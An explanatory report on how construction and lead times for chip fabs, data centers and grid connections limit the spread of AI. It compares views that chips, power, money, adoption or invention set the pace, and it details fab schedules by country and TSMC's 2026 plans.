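# Construction times for chip factories, data centers and power plants as a limit on the spread of AI

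## Why AI still has a physical scale-up stage

Artificial intelligence depends on chip factories, data centers and power plants. Once a company has trained a model, anyone who holds the file can copy it in minutes. But running a copy requires specialised chips, a building to house and cool them, and a steady supply of electricity. Someone has to build this infrastructure before anyone can use the copy.

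Most inventions go through a *scale-up stage* after they first work, while producers build enough capacity to supply everyone who wants them. Ordinary software mostly skipped this stage. Someone who bought a word processor already owned a computer to run it on, so the publisher only had to ship the disk. The largest AI models do not fit on a laptop or a phone, so companies run them for customers on machines that they must first buy or rent. Some observers think that physical supply now determines how fast AI spreads, while others point to money and workarounds that shorten the waits, to slow adoption by users, or to the invention of better models.

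### Copying a model and running it

*Training* produces a model and *inference* runs it for users. Both use *compute*, the computing capacity for AI, which analysts measure in chips, operations per second or gigawatts of power drawn. Training is the better-known use of compute. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) estimates that a recent training run for a leading model took around 10^26 calculations and that a single chatbot reply takes roughly 10^14. On those figures, a trillion replies take as many calculations as the training run, and a service with a billion users reaches that total once each user has sent a thousand messages. ChatGPT had roughly a billion weekly users in June 2026.

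In *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, uses the open model Kimi K2.6 to show where the cost of a reply comes from. The model has a trillion weights, the numbers set during training. At half a byte per weight, they take up 500 gigabytes, which a ten-gigabit network link can move in under seven minutes. The institute then calculated what happens when a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips runs the model for users.

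The model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for every token the chips have to read all 500 gigabytes of weights from memory again. The rack can do this in a little under a millisecond, so the reading takes about 0.9 seconds for an answer of 1,000 tokens. It takes the same time for one user as for several hundred, because a single pass over the weights can yield a token for each of them, so operators process many requests together. But the chips must also process each user's prompt separately, and store and reread a record of each conversation, which is a little over a quarter of a gigabyte in this example. With prompts of 8,000 tokens, the rack's arithmetic units are fully busy at around 870 simultaneous users, and additional users slow everybody down. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, which are typical of coding agents, the limit is about 130 users.

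Epoch AI fitted its calculation to 111 benchmark runs and found that the chips reached about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory bandwidth. By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold about 48,000 racks of this generation, which made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing capacity. At those speeds, the racks could together produce 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000-token prompts, but only 500 million with 128,000-token prompts.

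A company short of chips can get more tokens from each rack by serving more users at once, though each user then gets slower answers. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) models this trade-off between the cost per token and the speed at which each user receives tokens, given limits on arithmetic, memory, network bandwidth and latency. Once adding users no longer increases a rack's total output, the company needs another rack to produce more tokens.

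### One request, from the chip to the power plant

A prompt to Google's Gemini assistant travels to a data center, where software sends it to an AI computer made up of one or more trays of accelerator chips and a host tray with an ordinary processor and memory. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity, measured in live service. Accelerators accounted for 58% of that and the host's processor and memory for 25%. Another 10% went to idle machines, which Google keeps ready for surges in traffic and for failures, and 8% to cooling, power conversion and other overhead. The need for idle machines adds to construction, because a company has to build for its busiest hour. The measurement excludes training, the user's own device and the network outside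 Google.

A quarter of a watt-hour is very little, but the largest sites handle enormous numbers of requests and also train models. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle with about 1,037 megawatts of IT power, the capacity its computing hardware needs, as of November 2026. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. To include cooling and other overhead, Epoch AI multiplies IT power by about 1.2 for peak conditions at operators such as Amazon, which brings the whole site to roughly 1,240 megawatts.

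A finished data center can't run its chips until the grid operator approves a connection and a power line and substation deliver electricity. Power plants on the same grid have to generate that electricity at almost the moment the chips use it, because most grids can store only a little. Data centers use around 1.5% of the world's electricity, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026), but they cluster in a few places, and spare generation in one region does little to help a site in another. Ostrovsky reports that AI companies short of grid connections have started generating power on site, typically with natural gas.

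The accelerator chip is made in a *fab*, a factory that produces semiconductor chips on silicon wafers. According to the trade site SemiWiki, C.C. Wei, chief executive of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, told analysts that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up production. Answering an AI request therefore relies on decisions that companies made years earlier.

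### The spread of an ability and the growth of the best one

The *spread of capability* is the growth in the number of people and tasks that AI of a given ability serves. It differs from growth in the best ability available, which can be rapid even while few people have access to it. By May 2026, ability near the previous year's best was on sale at a fraction of the price of the current best. Kimi K2.6 scored 152 that month on Epoch AI's combined index of benchmark results, close to the score OpenAI's GPT-5 had reached the previous August and eight points behind GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. Kimi K2.6 cost $4 per million output tokens, and GPT-5.5 cost 7.5 times as much.

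Efficiency gains also let a fixed stock of machines serve more people. Elsworth and colleagues found that the energy for the median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold in the twelve months to May 2025, with a factor of 23 coming from improvements to the models. Some of that drop may reflect smaller models handling the typical prompt, because the method uses the average energy of whichever model serves the median prompt. That hardly matters to someone who wants the same answer as a year ago, but it does matter to someone who now wants an agent to work through a long task. Our World in Data cites International Energy Agency estimates of about 1.1 watt-hours of chip electricity for a standard request to an AI agent and around 50 for an agent request with reasoning. The number of people a data center can serve therefore depends heavily on what they use it for.

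### Lead time and throughput

*Lead time* is the time from the decision or order to the first useful output of a plant, machine or connection. *Throughput* is how much capacity is finished per year. A long lead time does not by itself reduce throughput. Suppose two shipyards each deliver twelve ships a year, but one takes a year to build each ship and the other takes three. The slower yard has 36 ships under construction at any moment and the faster yard has 12, so the slower yard ties up more money and space, and its new customers wait longer.

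A fixed throughput, by contrast, does cap growth. If the world has 100 units of computing capacity and the industry can finish 130 more each year, there will be 230 units after one year, which is the pace of a doubling every ten months. At the same throughput, there will be 360 units after two years and 490 after three, and annual growth will fall from 130% to 57% and then to 36%. Keeping the original pace would require about 528 units after two years and 1,213 after three. To keep that pace, throughput has to grow as fast as capacity does. So far it has grown quickly. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

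Lead time also determines how long a limit on throughput lasts. Raising the throughput of chips, for example, requires building or re-equipping a fab, which has its own lead time.

A project's *critical path* is the chain of dependent steps that determines its earliest finishing date. Suppose a data center's chips take six months to arrive, its building takes eighteen months and its grid connection takes thirty-six. If all the work starts on the same day, the data center opens after thirty-six months, and finishing the building six months early would not change that date.

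The *binding constraint* is the input whose increase would raise output now, while more of any other input would not. If an operator has 100 racks but only enough electricity for 60, its binding constraint is power, and buying more racks would not let it serve more users.

### Ordering ahead of demand

A buyer who knows how fast demand will grow can offset a long lead time by ordering early. If capacity is to double every D months, then after L months it must stand at 2^(L/D) times today's level. Anything that takes L months to build must be on order now to be ready by then. Existing capacity and orders together therefore have to add up to

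2^(L/D) × today's capacity.

A lead time of L = 36 months is within the range for a new fab, and the record power capacity of a single data center has doubled every D = 10 months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. At those values, capacity doubles 3.6 times during the lead time, which multiplies it by about 12 (2^3.6). For every unit in operation, the industry therefore needs about eleven more on order or under construction. If buyers place those orders and suppliers have the throughput to fill them, capacity doubles every ten months, just as it would with a lead time of one month.

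The difficulty is the forecast. A planner who expected a doubling every 12 months would order for 2^3, or 8 times today's capacity, and three years later would have about a third less than customers wanted. The same small misjudgement costs more as the lead time grows:

| Lead time | Ordered for (doubling every 12 months) | Needed (doubling every 10 months) | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2.0 times | 2.3 times | 13% |
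| 24 months | 4.0 times | 5.3 times | 24% |
| 36 months | 8.0 times | 12.1 times | 34% |
| 60 months | 32 times | 64 times | 50% |

Building too much is also expensive. A planner who builds for a 12-fold increase in demand when it rises only 8-fold has 50% more capacity than customers will pay for. Chipmakers bear the loss from an idle fab directly, while much of the harm from a shortage falls on their customers, so chipmakers have some reason to prefer the low forecast.

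TSMC's experience in 2026 shows how quickly a forecast can go wrong. In TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), held in January, Wei said that the company now engages with customers at least two to three years in advance, and he forecast revenue growth of close to 30% for 2026. By July the forecast was slightly above 40%, as S&P Global (2026) reports, and planned capital spending had risen from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion. The July forecast was for about 8% more revenue than the January one, which was made when the year had already begun. Some of the extra output could come from existing plant, since in January TSMC was converting older production lines to a newer process and pulling fab schedules forward. But by July its fabs were 96.6% in use, which left little spare capacity.

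Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (September 2025) argues that ordering ahead does not solve the problem, because investors unsure of their returns will want to see one round of spending pay off before they commit to the next. Longer lead times therefore mean slower growth. Renting chips takes almost no time, while building a new leading-edge fab takes four to five years, and the article estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. On this reasoning, a trillion-dollar cluster that would arrive around 2030 if the trend continued would instead arrive around 2035.

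This claim is about what investors will risk, and by the article's own account it fails if they can judge returns without waiting for deployment. There is no clear sign so far that they are waiting. Cloud companies were going directly to TSMC to ask for capacity in January 2026, and Epoch AI finds only statistically insignificant signs of further slowing in chip sales since 2024. The mechanism is still plausible, and it would have the largest effect if revenues disappointed while a large volume of orders was still under construction.

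Shortening a step, however slow, can bring useful AI to more people sooner only if that step is on the critical path. Even then, it brings one project forward, while lasting faster growth also needs more throughput. The step most worth shortening may also differ by date. Next year's users depend on chips and power connections already on order, while those of 2030 may depend on a fab that nobody has yet decided to build. If customers are not ready to use the capacity when it opens, the step worth shortening is outside construction.

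## Four views of what sets the pace

Analysts disagree about which step is worth shortening. A forecaster's answer affects when they expect *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did, and how quickly they expect it to reach people once it exists.

### Physical supply sets the pace

Dylan Patel, who founded the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, argues in the podcast interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* (March 2026) that chips will be the main limit for the rest of the decade. His argument starts from construction times. He says a data center takes less than a year to build, and that Amazon has done it in eight months. A fab takes two to three years, and the tools inside it also have long lead times.

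Until recently the industry could make more AI chips without waiting for new fabs, because it could shift production away from phones and PCs. Patel says this is no longer possible, and that Nvidia is now the largest customer of both TSMC and the memory maker SK Hynix. Further growth requires new fabs, which need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography tools to print the finest layers of advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these tools. Patel expects them to become the limit on production by 2028 or 2029. He calculates that if every EUV tool in the world in 2030 were used for AI, they could produce about 200 gigawatts' worth of AI chips a year.

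ASML could in principle expand, but Patel gives two reasons why it won't do so quickly. Chip suppliers have lived through booms and busts, and most don't believe the forecasts of AI demand. The main parts of the tool also come from separate, very specialised supply chains, which take a long time to expand even after someone decides to do it. Meanwhile, high prices mostly move existing chips from one customer to another. Patel has seen AI companies sign two- to three-year contracts for the H100, an older Nvidia chip, at up to $2.40 an hour, when it costs about $1.40 an hour to provide. Those companies outbid other users without increasing the number of H100s.

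Writers who study the grid see delays in connecting to it as a more immediate limit. Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* argues that the United States has enough electricity for its data centers but struggles to deliver it. Before a grid operator connects a new power plant or a very large customer, it has to model how the connection would change power flows at peak load, and the local utility may then have to build upgrades. Operators process requests in order of arrival and charge almost nothing for a place in the queue, so developers file speculative and duplicate requests. Developers eventually withdrew 72% of the requests they had made since 2000, and each withdrawal can force the operator to redo its studies of projects later in the queue.

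The median power plant waited less than 20 months to connect to the grid in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. Data centers wait in a separate queue with a similar backlog. In October 2025, data centers seeking to connect to the main Texas grid totaled 143.5 gigawatts, while that grid's record demand was 85.9 gigawatts. The article treats on-site generation as a stopgap because grid power is more reliable and, on average, cheaper.

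The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, made a related argument in late 2024 about building in the United States only. The computation used in the largest training runs had been growing about fivefold a year. The institute calculated that training for longer and using chips more fully would offset only about 18 months of that growth. After that, developers would need bigger clusters, with around a million chips and five gigawatts of power by 2030. Shortages of memory and advanced packaging (the step that joins processor and memory chips into one unit) affect every country, so the institute saw power as the main barrier particular to the United States. AI's worldwide power demand could grow by more than 130 gigawatts by 2030, while American generation was forecast to grow by 30 gigawatts. The institute recommended generating power on site because new transmission lines and grid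 connections faced delays of ten years.

If chips are the limit, a forecaster can estimate the maximum use of AI several years ahead by counting EUV tools. If a model that can do most office work were invented in 2028, the chips then in existence would limit how many people could use it, and its owner would ration access, probably by price. Forecasts would therefore need one date for the invention and a later one for its wide use. If American electricity is the limit, it may affect where companies build more than when. The Institute for Progress concluded that, if trends at the time continued, most new AI data center capacity would have to be built abroad.

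### Physical supply bends to money

Patel holds nearly the opposite view on power. He expects the engineering to be hard but thinks AI companies will get the electricity they need because they can afford solutions that most customers would reject.

Electricity is a small part of the cost of computing. By Patel's figures, doubling the price of power would raise the cost of an H100 from $1.40 an hour to about $1.50. A combined-cycle gas plant, the most efficient kind, costs about $1,500 per kilowatt to build. A buyer who can't get one might pay up to $3,500 per kilowatt for another source of power, which would add up to $2 billion to the cost of a one-gigawatt plant. Patel puts the rent on a gigawatt of AI computing at roughly $10 billion a year, so an extra $2 billion is about ten weeks' rent, before allowing for spare capacity and overheads. A buyer facing a wait of several years for a grid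 connection would gladly pay that.

The money only helps if there is equipment to buy. Three companies make combined-cycle turbines, but Patel counts more than 16 manufacturers of gas-fired generating equipment. Data center developers can also buy converted aircraft engines, ship engines, fuel cells, or solar panels with batteries. He thinks each option could supply tens of gigawatts. Labor is a more serious problem, and he expects electricians' wages to double or triple. He also expects builders to move work into Asian factories, which could ship whole rows of servers with the power and cooling equipment already fitted.

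Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) agree with *Works in Progress* that connections are slow, but are more pessimistic about supply. In *US Grid Constraints*, a SemiAnalysis report that Patel co-wrote, they expect the American grid to run out of spare capacity by 2027. They also describe utilities that offer a developer 500 megawatts for 2027 and later push the date back to 2029, often without paying a penalty. But they expect the largest customers to bypass the grid. An AI company can earn tens of billions of dollars a year from a gigawatt of computing, so it cares more about getting power on a known date than about getting it cheaply.

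Some buyers also now accept less reliable power. An on-site plant that almost never fails needs a lot of spare equipment, which used to make on-site power too expensive. Meta now aims for many of its own AI data centers to run only 99% of the time, and these have no backup generators. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues forecast that on-site plants will power well over half of new American data centers from 2028. They expect the country to add 84 gigawatts of data center capacity a year by 2030, up from 21 gigawatts in 2026.

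Patel doesn't extend this argument to chips, because a buyer who can't get an EUV tool has no substitute. He suggests that an investor could offer ASML a billion dollars for the right to buy ten tools two years later, then sell that right once others noticed the shortage, though he doubts ASML would agree. Someone more confident in what money can do might answer that large enough orders, placed early enough, would persuade ASML's suppliers to expand too.

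If spending more can overcome the physical limits, shortages make AI more expensive but rarely delay it for long. A forecaster should then pay most attention to revenue and investment. The forecast would also be sensitive to disappointing returns, because customers pay extra for speed only while they expect high returns.

### Adoption sets the pace

In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the slowest part of AI's spread comes after the model and the hardware are ready. By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, so they expect its effects to be profound but to take decades.

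"AI as Normal Technology" divides the path from a new method to its effects on society into four steps. *Invention* produces the method, such as the large language model. *Innovation* turns it into products. *Adoption* is the decision by a person, team or firm to use a product, and *diffusion* is the wider social process by which adoption grows. Diffusion may require firms to reorganise and legislators to change the law. In this view, each step has a speed limit, so a sudden advance in methods doesn't produce a sudden change in the economy.

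Safety is one limit. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting criminal behaviour or child maltreatment. Most used simple statistical techniques that were decades old. The two researchers attribute much of this lag to the difficulty of testing a complex model for every situation in which it will be used. Epic, a health-records company, sold a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis, so the tests relied on information that hospitals would not have when they needed a prediction. Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration and laws such as the EU AI Act add to the caution.

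Reliability is another limit. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned to beat any human at chess after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better technology allowed more realistic driving, which supplied better data. That took more than two decades because developers could expand each round of driving only as far as safety allowed. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay calls this the "capability-reliability gap" and applies it to AI agents that book travel or deal with customers, whose mistakes are too serious for them to learn freely on the job. Kapoor and Narayanan have since co-written the Berkman Klein Center's *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), which proposes that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy because reliability has lagged behind.

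Organisations are slow to change even where mistakes do little harm. Much of the knowledge a firm relies on is in its employees' heads, so AI developers can't simply collect it as training data, and each industry or even each firm may have to work out for itself how to use AI. The essay compares this with electrification. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little to raise measured productivity. The gains came years after generating equipment had become widely available, when factory owners rebuilt their plants around production lines, gave workers more autonomy and changed how they hired and trained them.

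For the same reason, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish access from use. A company can release a model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but people still need time to change how they work. In one survey they cite, 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, yet it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. They think benchmarks add to the confusion. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but the exam tests recall of legal knowledge more than the judgement lawyers use to prepare a case.

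In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor answered their critics in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, had been surprised that they wrote so little about *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems. They replied that the main obstacles to deploying powerful AI lie outside the technology, so an AI system can't remove them by improving its own design. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-20th-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. They also find that AI often speeds up parts of a job that weren't holding it back. In law, competing parties may both use AI to do more work. Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the legal example in February 2026 in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, an article written with Justin Curl.

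Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't depend on AI hitting a technical ceiling, so the quality of a new model is weak evidence for or against it. They made this point after disappointment with GPT-5 made some people more receptive to their essay. They admit in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

When the *AI 2027* team asked what the world would look like in 2027, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that it would be much like 2025. They decline to describe 2035 or 2045 because they think too much depends on political and institutional choices. They don't discuss how long chip factories take to build, but their argument implies that if organisations need a decade or two to change, opening a data center two years late hardly affects when the wider economy benefits.

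### Invention sets the pace

Better models can raise the output of hardware that companies already own. The Institute for Progress estimated in 2024 that advances in algorithms cut the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the computation that trains one model today could train 27 equally good ones three years from now, which is about as long as it takes to build a fab. Running models also takes less energy than it did, as the 33-fold fall in energy per Gemini prompt illustrates.

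Patel also argues that demand for hardware rises with the quality of the models. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 is better than GPT-4 and cheaper to run, so an H100 produces more text with it, and customers value that text more. He guesses that the most GPT-4's output could have earned was between a few billion and tens of billions of dollars, and that the figure for GPT-5.4 is probably more than a hundred billion. An H100 was therefore worth more in early 2026 than three years earlier, even though Nvidia had released much faster chips.

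Google's orders fit the same pattern. According to Patel's reconstruction, its leaders realized how much computing they needed only after two new models, Gemini 3 and Nano Banana, had sharply increased user numbers. They asked TSMC for more chips and learned that they could get perhaps another 5–10% for 2026.

That story can equally support the view that chips are the limit, which is Patel's reading. The Institute for Progress also sees better algorithms as a reason to build more, since each chip then yields more performance. The view that invention sets the pace also requires believing that models can improve faster than companies can add hardware, and that this improvement doesn't depend on more hardware.

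People usually believe this because they think AI may take over AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes how the company's staff went from pasting in short pieces of chatbot code to using agents that write entire files, and discusses the possibility of systems that fully build their own successors. Alexander is close to this position, since he treats recursive self-improvement as a central point of disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor. A researcher who accepts the premise could still expect such systems to run short of chips for their experiments.

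If invention does set the pace, transformative AI could arrive earlier than one would expect from counting fabs and power plants, because a research advance can spread to installed chips as a software update. The date would also be harder to predict. Builders publish schedules and satellites can photograph their sites, but outsiders get little warning of a new idea. If research stalled, transformative AI would arrive later than the construction count implies, and companies would be left with data centers built for models that were never developed.

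### The facts in dispute

Part of the disagreement is about how long each step takes. Patel's figure of less than a year for a data center covers construction, while a developer waiting for a utility may count from the day it applied for power. The typical time can also be much longer than the fastest, and buyers who pay for speed care mostly about the fastest.

It is also unclear whether these times are slow by historical standards. Five years for a grid connection is long when the largest data centers have been doubling in capacity every ten months. But five years may be ordinary for a large industrial project, in which case AI would be unusual mainly for how fast demand has grown.

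The main bottleneck keeps changing. Patel says that advanced packaging, power and data centers each held the industry back before chips became the bottleneck again. The Institute for Progress could therefore have been right that power was the main limit in the United States in 2024, even if Patel is right that chips are the main limit in 2026.

The remaining question is what people would do with more compute. If providers are rationing access, more chips would soon bring AI to more users, but many would sit idle if firms are still working out how to use what they have. Researchers could use those chips instead, which would speed up invention if they have more ideas than they can test. AI companies have to choose every day between serving customers and running experiments, because the same chips can do both.

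## How long chip factories take and what limits their output

Patel's argument that chips are the main limit depends on how long fabs take to build and how much they can produce once they open. C.C. Wei's rule of thumb is two to three years to build a fab and one or two more to ramp up production, but this applies to an experienced company. These times vary a lot between countries, and a finished fab can still run short of tools, memory or packaging.

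### The steps of a fab project

A chipmaker first needs a site, and *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, lists the requirements. The site can cover hundreds of acres. It needs to be free of earthquakes and well away from highways and railways, because vibration disturbs the tools. It also needs to be within reach of an international airport, because most of the industry's goods travel by air. A modern factory uses around five million gallons of water a day, and the most advanced ones use as much electricity in a year as 50,000 homes.

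Permits and design come next. Exyte, an engineering company that builds chip plants, estimates that this step takes 6–13 months in Taiwan and 14–20 months in the United States, according to Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*. Exyte assumes in its schedules that construction starts as early as possible, which can be before the design is complete.

Builders then put up the *shell*, the structure that will hold the equipment, and fit out the *cleanroom*, a hall with filtered air that keeps dust off the wafers. Exyte allows 13 months for construction in Taiwan and 24 in the United States. A leading-edge fab takes 30–40 million hours of work, 83,000 tons of steel and 5,600 miles of electrical wiring. The structure costs $4–6 billion, out of more than $20 billion for the whole plant.

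Most of the remaining money goes on tools. A typical cleanroom holds about 2,000 of them, and each needs around 50 connections to utilities and process equipment, or about 100,000 in all. EUV tools are especially slow to install. ASML assembles each one in the Netherlands, takes it apart, ships it in 40 freight containers, then rebuilds and tests it at the customer's fab. Patel says this takes many months.

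*Qualification* overlaps with installation. Engineers run test wafers until the process reliably produces working chips, and customers check their own designs. TSMC's second fab in Arizona gives an idea of how long the two steps take together. The building was complete by April 2026 (TSMC, *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026), and TSMC plans to start volume production at least 14 months later, in the third quarter of 2027 (Observer, *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges*, 2026).

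The last step is the *production ramp*, when output and *yield* (the share of chips that work) rise to the planned level. Chipmakers label each generation of their manufacturing process in nanometers, with smaller numbers for newer generations. TSMC's newest, the 2-nanometer process, entered volume production in late 2025. It brought in 3% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 8% in the third. Observer reports that TSMC expects to more than double the capacity of the 2-nanometer family in 2027.

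### Comparing countries

VerWey used World Fab Forecast, an industry database, to measure how long fabs take to build. His sample covers 635 fabs on new sites that started construction in 1990 or later and were in production by the end of 2020. The average time from the start of construction to the start of production was 682 days, a little under two years. Japan was fastest at 584 days, followed by South Korea at 620, Taiwan at 654 and China at 701. The Americas averaged 736 days, and only Southeast Asia was slower.

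Size made little difference to construction time. For fabs that could process at least 100,000 wafers a month, the regional averages ranged from 655 to 731 days. The United States built no fabs of this size.

American construction also slowed, from an average of 665 days per fab in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, while the number of new projects fell from 55 to 22. With only 22 projects, a few slow ones could have raised the 2010s average considerably. But the sample leaves out fabs that had not reached production by the end of 2020, so it may understate delays in the 2010s. Fabs became more complicated, which could explain some of the slowdown, but Taiwan's average rose only from 610 to 642 days while its companies were building some of the world's most advanced fabs.

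Exyte's 2025 comparison shows a much wider gap, with 19 months in Taiwan and 38 in the United States. The two sources measure different parts of a project. Exyte counts permits and design, which VerWey leaves out, and stops when construction ends. VerWey continues until production starts, so his figures include the time spent installing tools.

| Region | Exyte: months before construction | Exyte: months of construction | Exyte: total | VerWey: months from construction start to production, 1990–2020 |
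|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 6 | 13 | 19 | 21 |
| Singapore and Malaysia | 7 | 16 | 23 | 26 (all of Southeast Asia) |
| Europe | 10 | 24 | 34 | 23 (with the Middle East) |
| United States | 14 | 24 | 38 | 24 (all of the Americas) |

The wait for chips from a new fab includes the months before construction starts. Adding Exyte's figures for those months to VerWey's averages for the 2010s gives about 27 months in Taiwan and 44 in the United States. These totals are rough because the figures come from different fabs and years, but the Taiwanese total fits Wei's two to three years and the American total is well above that range.

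### American permits

An American factory that would emit large amounts of air pollution needs a permit under the Clean Air Act before construction starts. The permitting agency has up to a year to decide once the application is complete. Chip factories also use specialised chemicals and gases that need permits, and VerWey warns that these permits can delay or halt operations.

The National Environmental Policy Act requires a separate environmental review of major federal actions, which can include funding a private project. Chipmakers that accepted subsidies under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 to build in the United States therefore risked having their projects reviewed. In October 2024 Congress exempted some subsidised factories, including those that started construction before the end of that year and those for which the government paid only a small share of the cost. The exemption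 didn't change the rules on air permits.

Tom's Hardware concludes from Exyte's figures that the exemption was not enough for the United States to catch up with Taiwan. The figures can't support that conclusion, because they were published too soon after the law for any fab to have gone through the whole process.

Even so, faster permits would close less than half of the 19-month gap between Exyte's American and Taiwanese totals, because eight of those months come before construction and eleven during it. Exyte says Taiwanese crews work around the clock, and builders there know the job well enough to need fewer detailed drawings. American builders could gain some of that experience by completing more fabs. Wei told analysts in April 2026 that TSMC had learned a lot in Arizona and was much more confident of making good progress there than a year earlier.

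### TSMC's schedule in 2026

Wei gave his rule of thumb in April 2026, when analysts asked how long the shortage would last and whether Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip factory, would take business from TSMC. He said there were "no shortcuts" for anyone and that he expected supply to remain very tight.

In July, on TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), he said it now takes five to seven years to develop a new process such as A14, the successor to the 2-nanometer generation, build the capacity and ramp it up. This longer figure includes years of research that a company doesn't have to repeat when it builds another fab for a process it already uses.

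By the October call, TSMC had nearly 20 plants under way, some of them for packaging, with 13 in Taiwan and five or six abroad. NOWnews' *台積電法說／魏哲家放話拿下全部生意* (2026) gives the dates for the 3-nanometer process, which many AI chips use. A new fab in Tainan, Taiwan, should start volume production in the first half of 2027, and the second Arizona fab should follow in the third quarter, slightly ahead of schedule. TSMC has also decided to build another Tainan fab, due in the first half of 2028, and its second fab in Kumamoto, Japan, is due the same year.

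Some of these dates look too early to fit Wei's rule. TSMC announced the first of the two Tainan fabs in April 2026, less than 15 months before the latest planned start of production. It most likely began work, or already had a suitable building, before telling investors, so outsiders who count from the announcement will underestimate the lead time.

TSMC started building its first Kumamoto fab in April 2022, and Futunn (2025) reports that it has been in volume production since late 2024, about two years and eight months later. TSMC's first Arizona fab took about three and a half years, from April 2021 to the end of 2024. TSMC attributed part of the delay to a shortage of workers who could install the tools. Arizona's chips are also several generations more advanced than Kumamoto's, so location explains only some of the difference.

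Intel's project in Ohio has taken much longer. The company announced two fabs there in January 2022 and planned to start production in 2025. In February 2025 it moved the opening of the first one to 2030 or 2031. Intel said it wanted to match the opening to demand and could speed up again if customers asked. Because Intel chose to slow down, the delay is little evidence of how fast anyone can build a fab, but it does show that uncertain demand can set back an announced fab by five or six years.

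TSMC worries about demand too, even during a shortage. Wei said on a call in July that he believed each customer was truthful about how many chips it needed, but that the total could not be right. TSMC therefore checks whether its customers' data centers are progressing, so that its chips don't end up in storage. On the same call, TSMC said it would invest another $100 billion in Arizona, enough for at least four more plants, but gave no firm timetable because the pace would depend on the market.

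### What a finished fab still needs

TSMC is short of cleanroom space for its advanced processes. When an analyst raised this in April, Wei replied that the company was speeding up cleanroom construction and tool purchases. It also plans to wind down two old fabs in Taiwan that process smaller wafers and use the space for leading-edge work.

TSMC says it can get the tools to fill that space. Wendell Huang, its chief financial officer, said in July that the company saw no bottlenecks to its expansion plans, because it works with toolmakers well in advance. But the toolmaker ASML expects demand to exceed its production capacity in both 2027 and 2028, and some customers already want to order for 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). TSMC may have secured the tools it needs by ordering early, in which case its competitors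 would have to wait.

To run a large AI model, a processor needs *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data quickly. According to Patel, a gigawatt of data center capacity with Nvidia's Rubin chips takes about 170,000 wafers of memory and 61,000 wafers of processors and other logic chips. Memory makers therefore supply nearly three quarters of the wafers, and they need their own fabs and EUV tools.

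Memory makers have started to expand. They accounted for 46% of ASML's equipment sales in the third quarter of 2026, and ASML expects its sales to them to grow by about 75% over the year. Those tools will take time to install, and the memory shortage has already raised prices enough to weaken demand for cheaper phones and PCs. The memory and processor shortages are connected because TSMC makes the bottom chip of some HBM stacks on its 3-nanometer lines.

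The processor and memory then go to advanced packaging, which TSMC does with a process called CoWoS. Wei said in July that packaging capacity was so tight that it was limiting his customers' growth, and that he welcomed competing technology. In October CoWoS was still in short supply, even though TSMC expands its capacity substantially every year.

Packages are also getting larger. 周 (2026), in *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心*, reports that TSMC now makes packages 5.5 times as large as the area a lithography tool exposes at once, and plans one 14 times that area for 2028, with up to 20 HBM stacks. A line that makes larger packages will produce fewer of them, though each can do more computing. Patel still considers packaging a less lasting problem than chips because it is much simpler and companies can expand it faster.

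### How many chips the EUV tools can print

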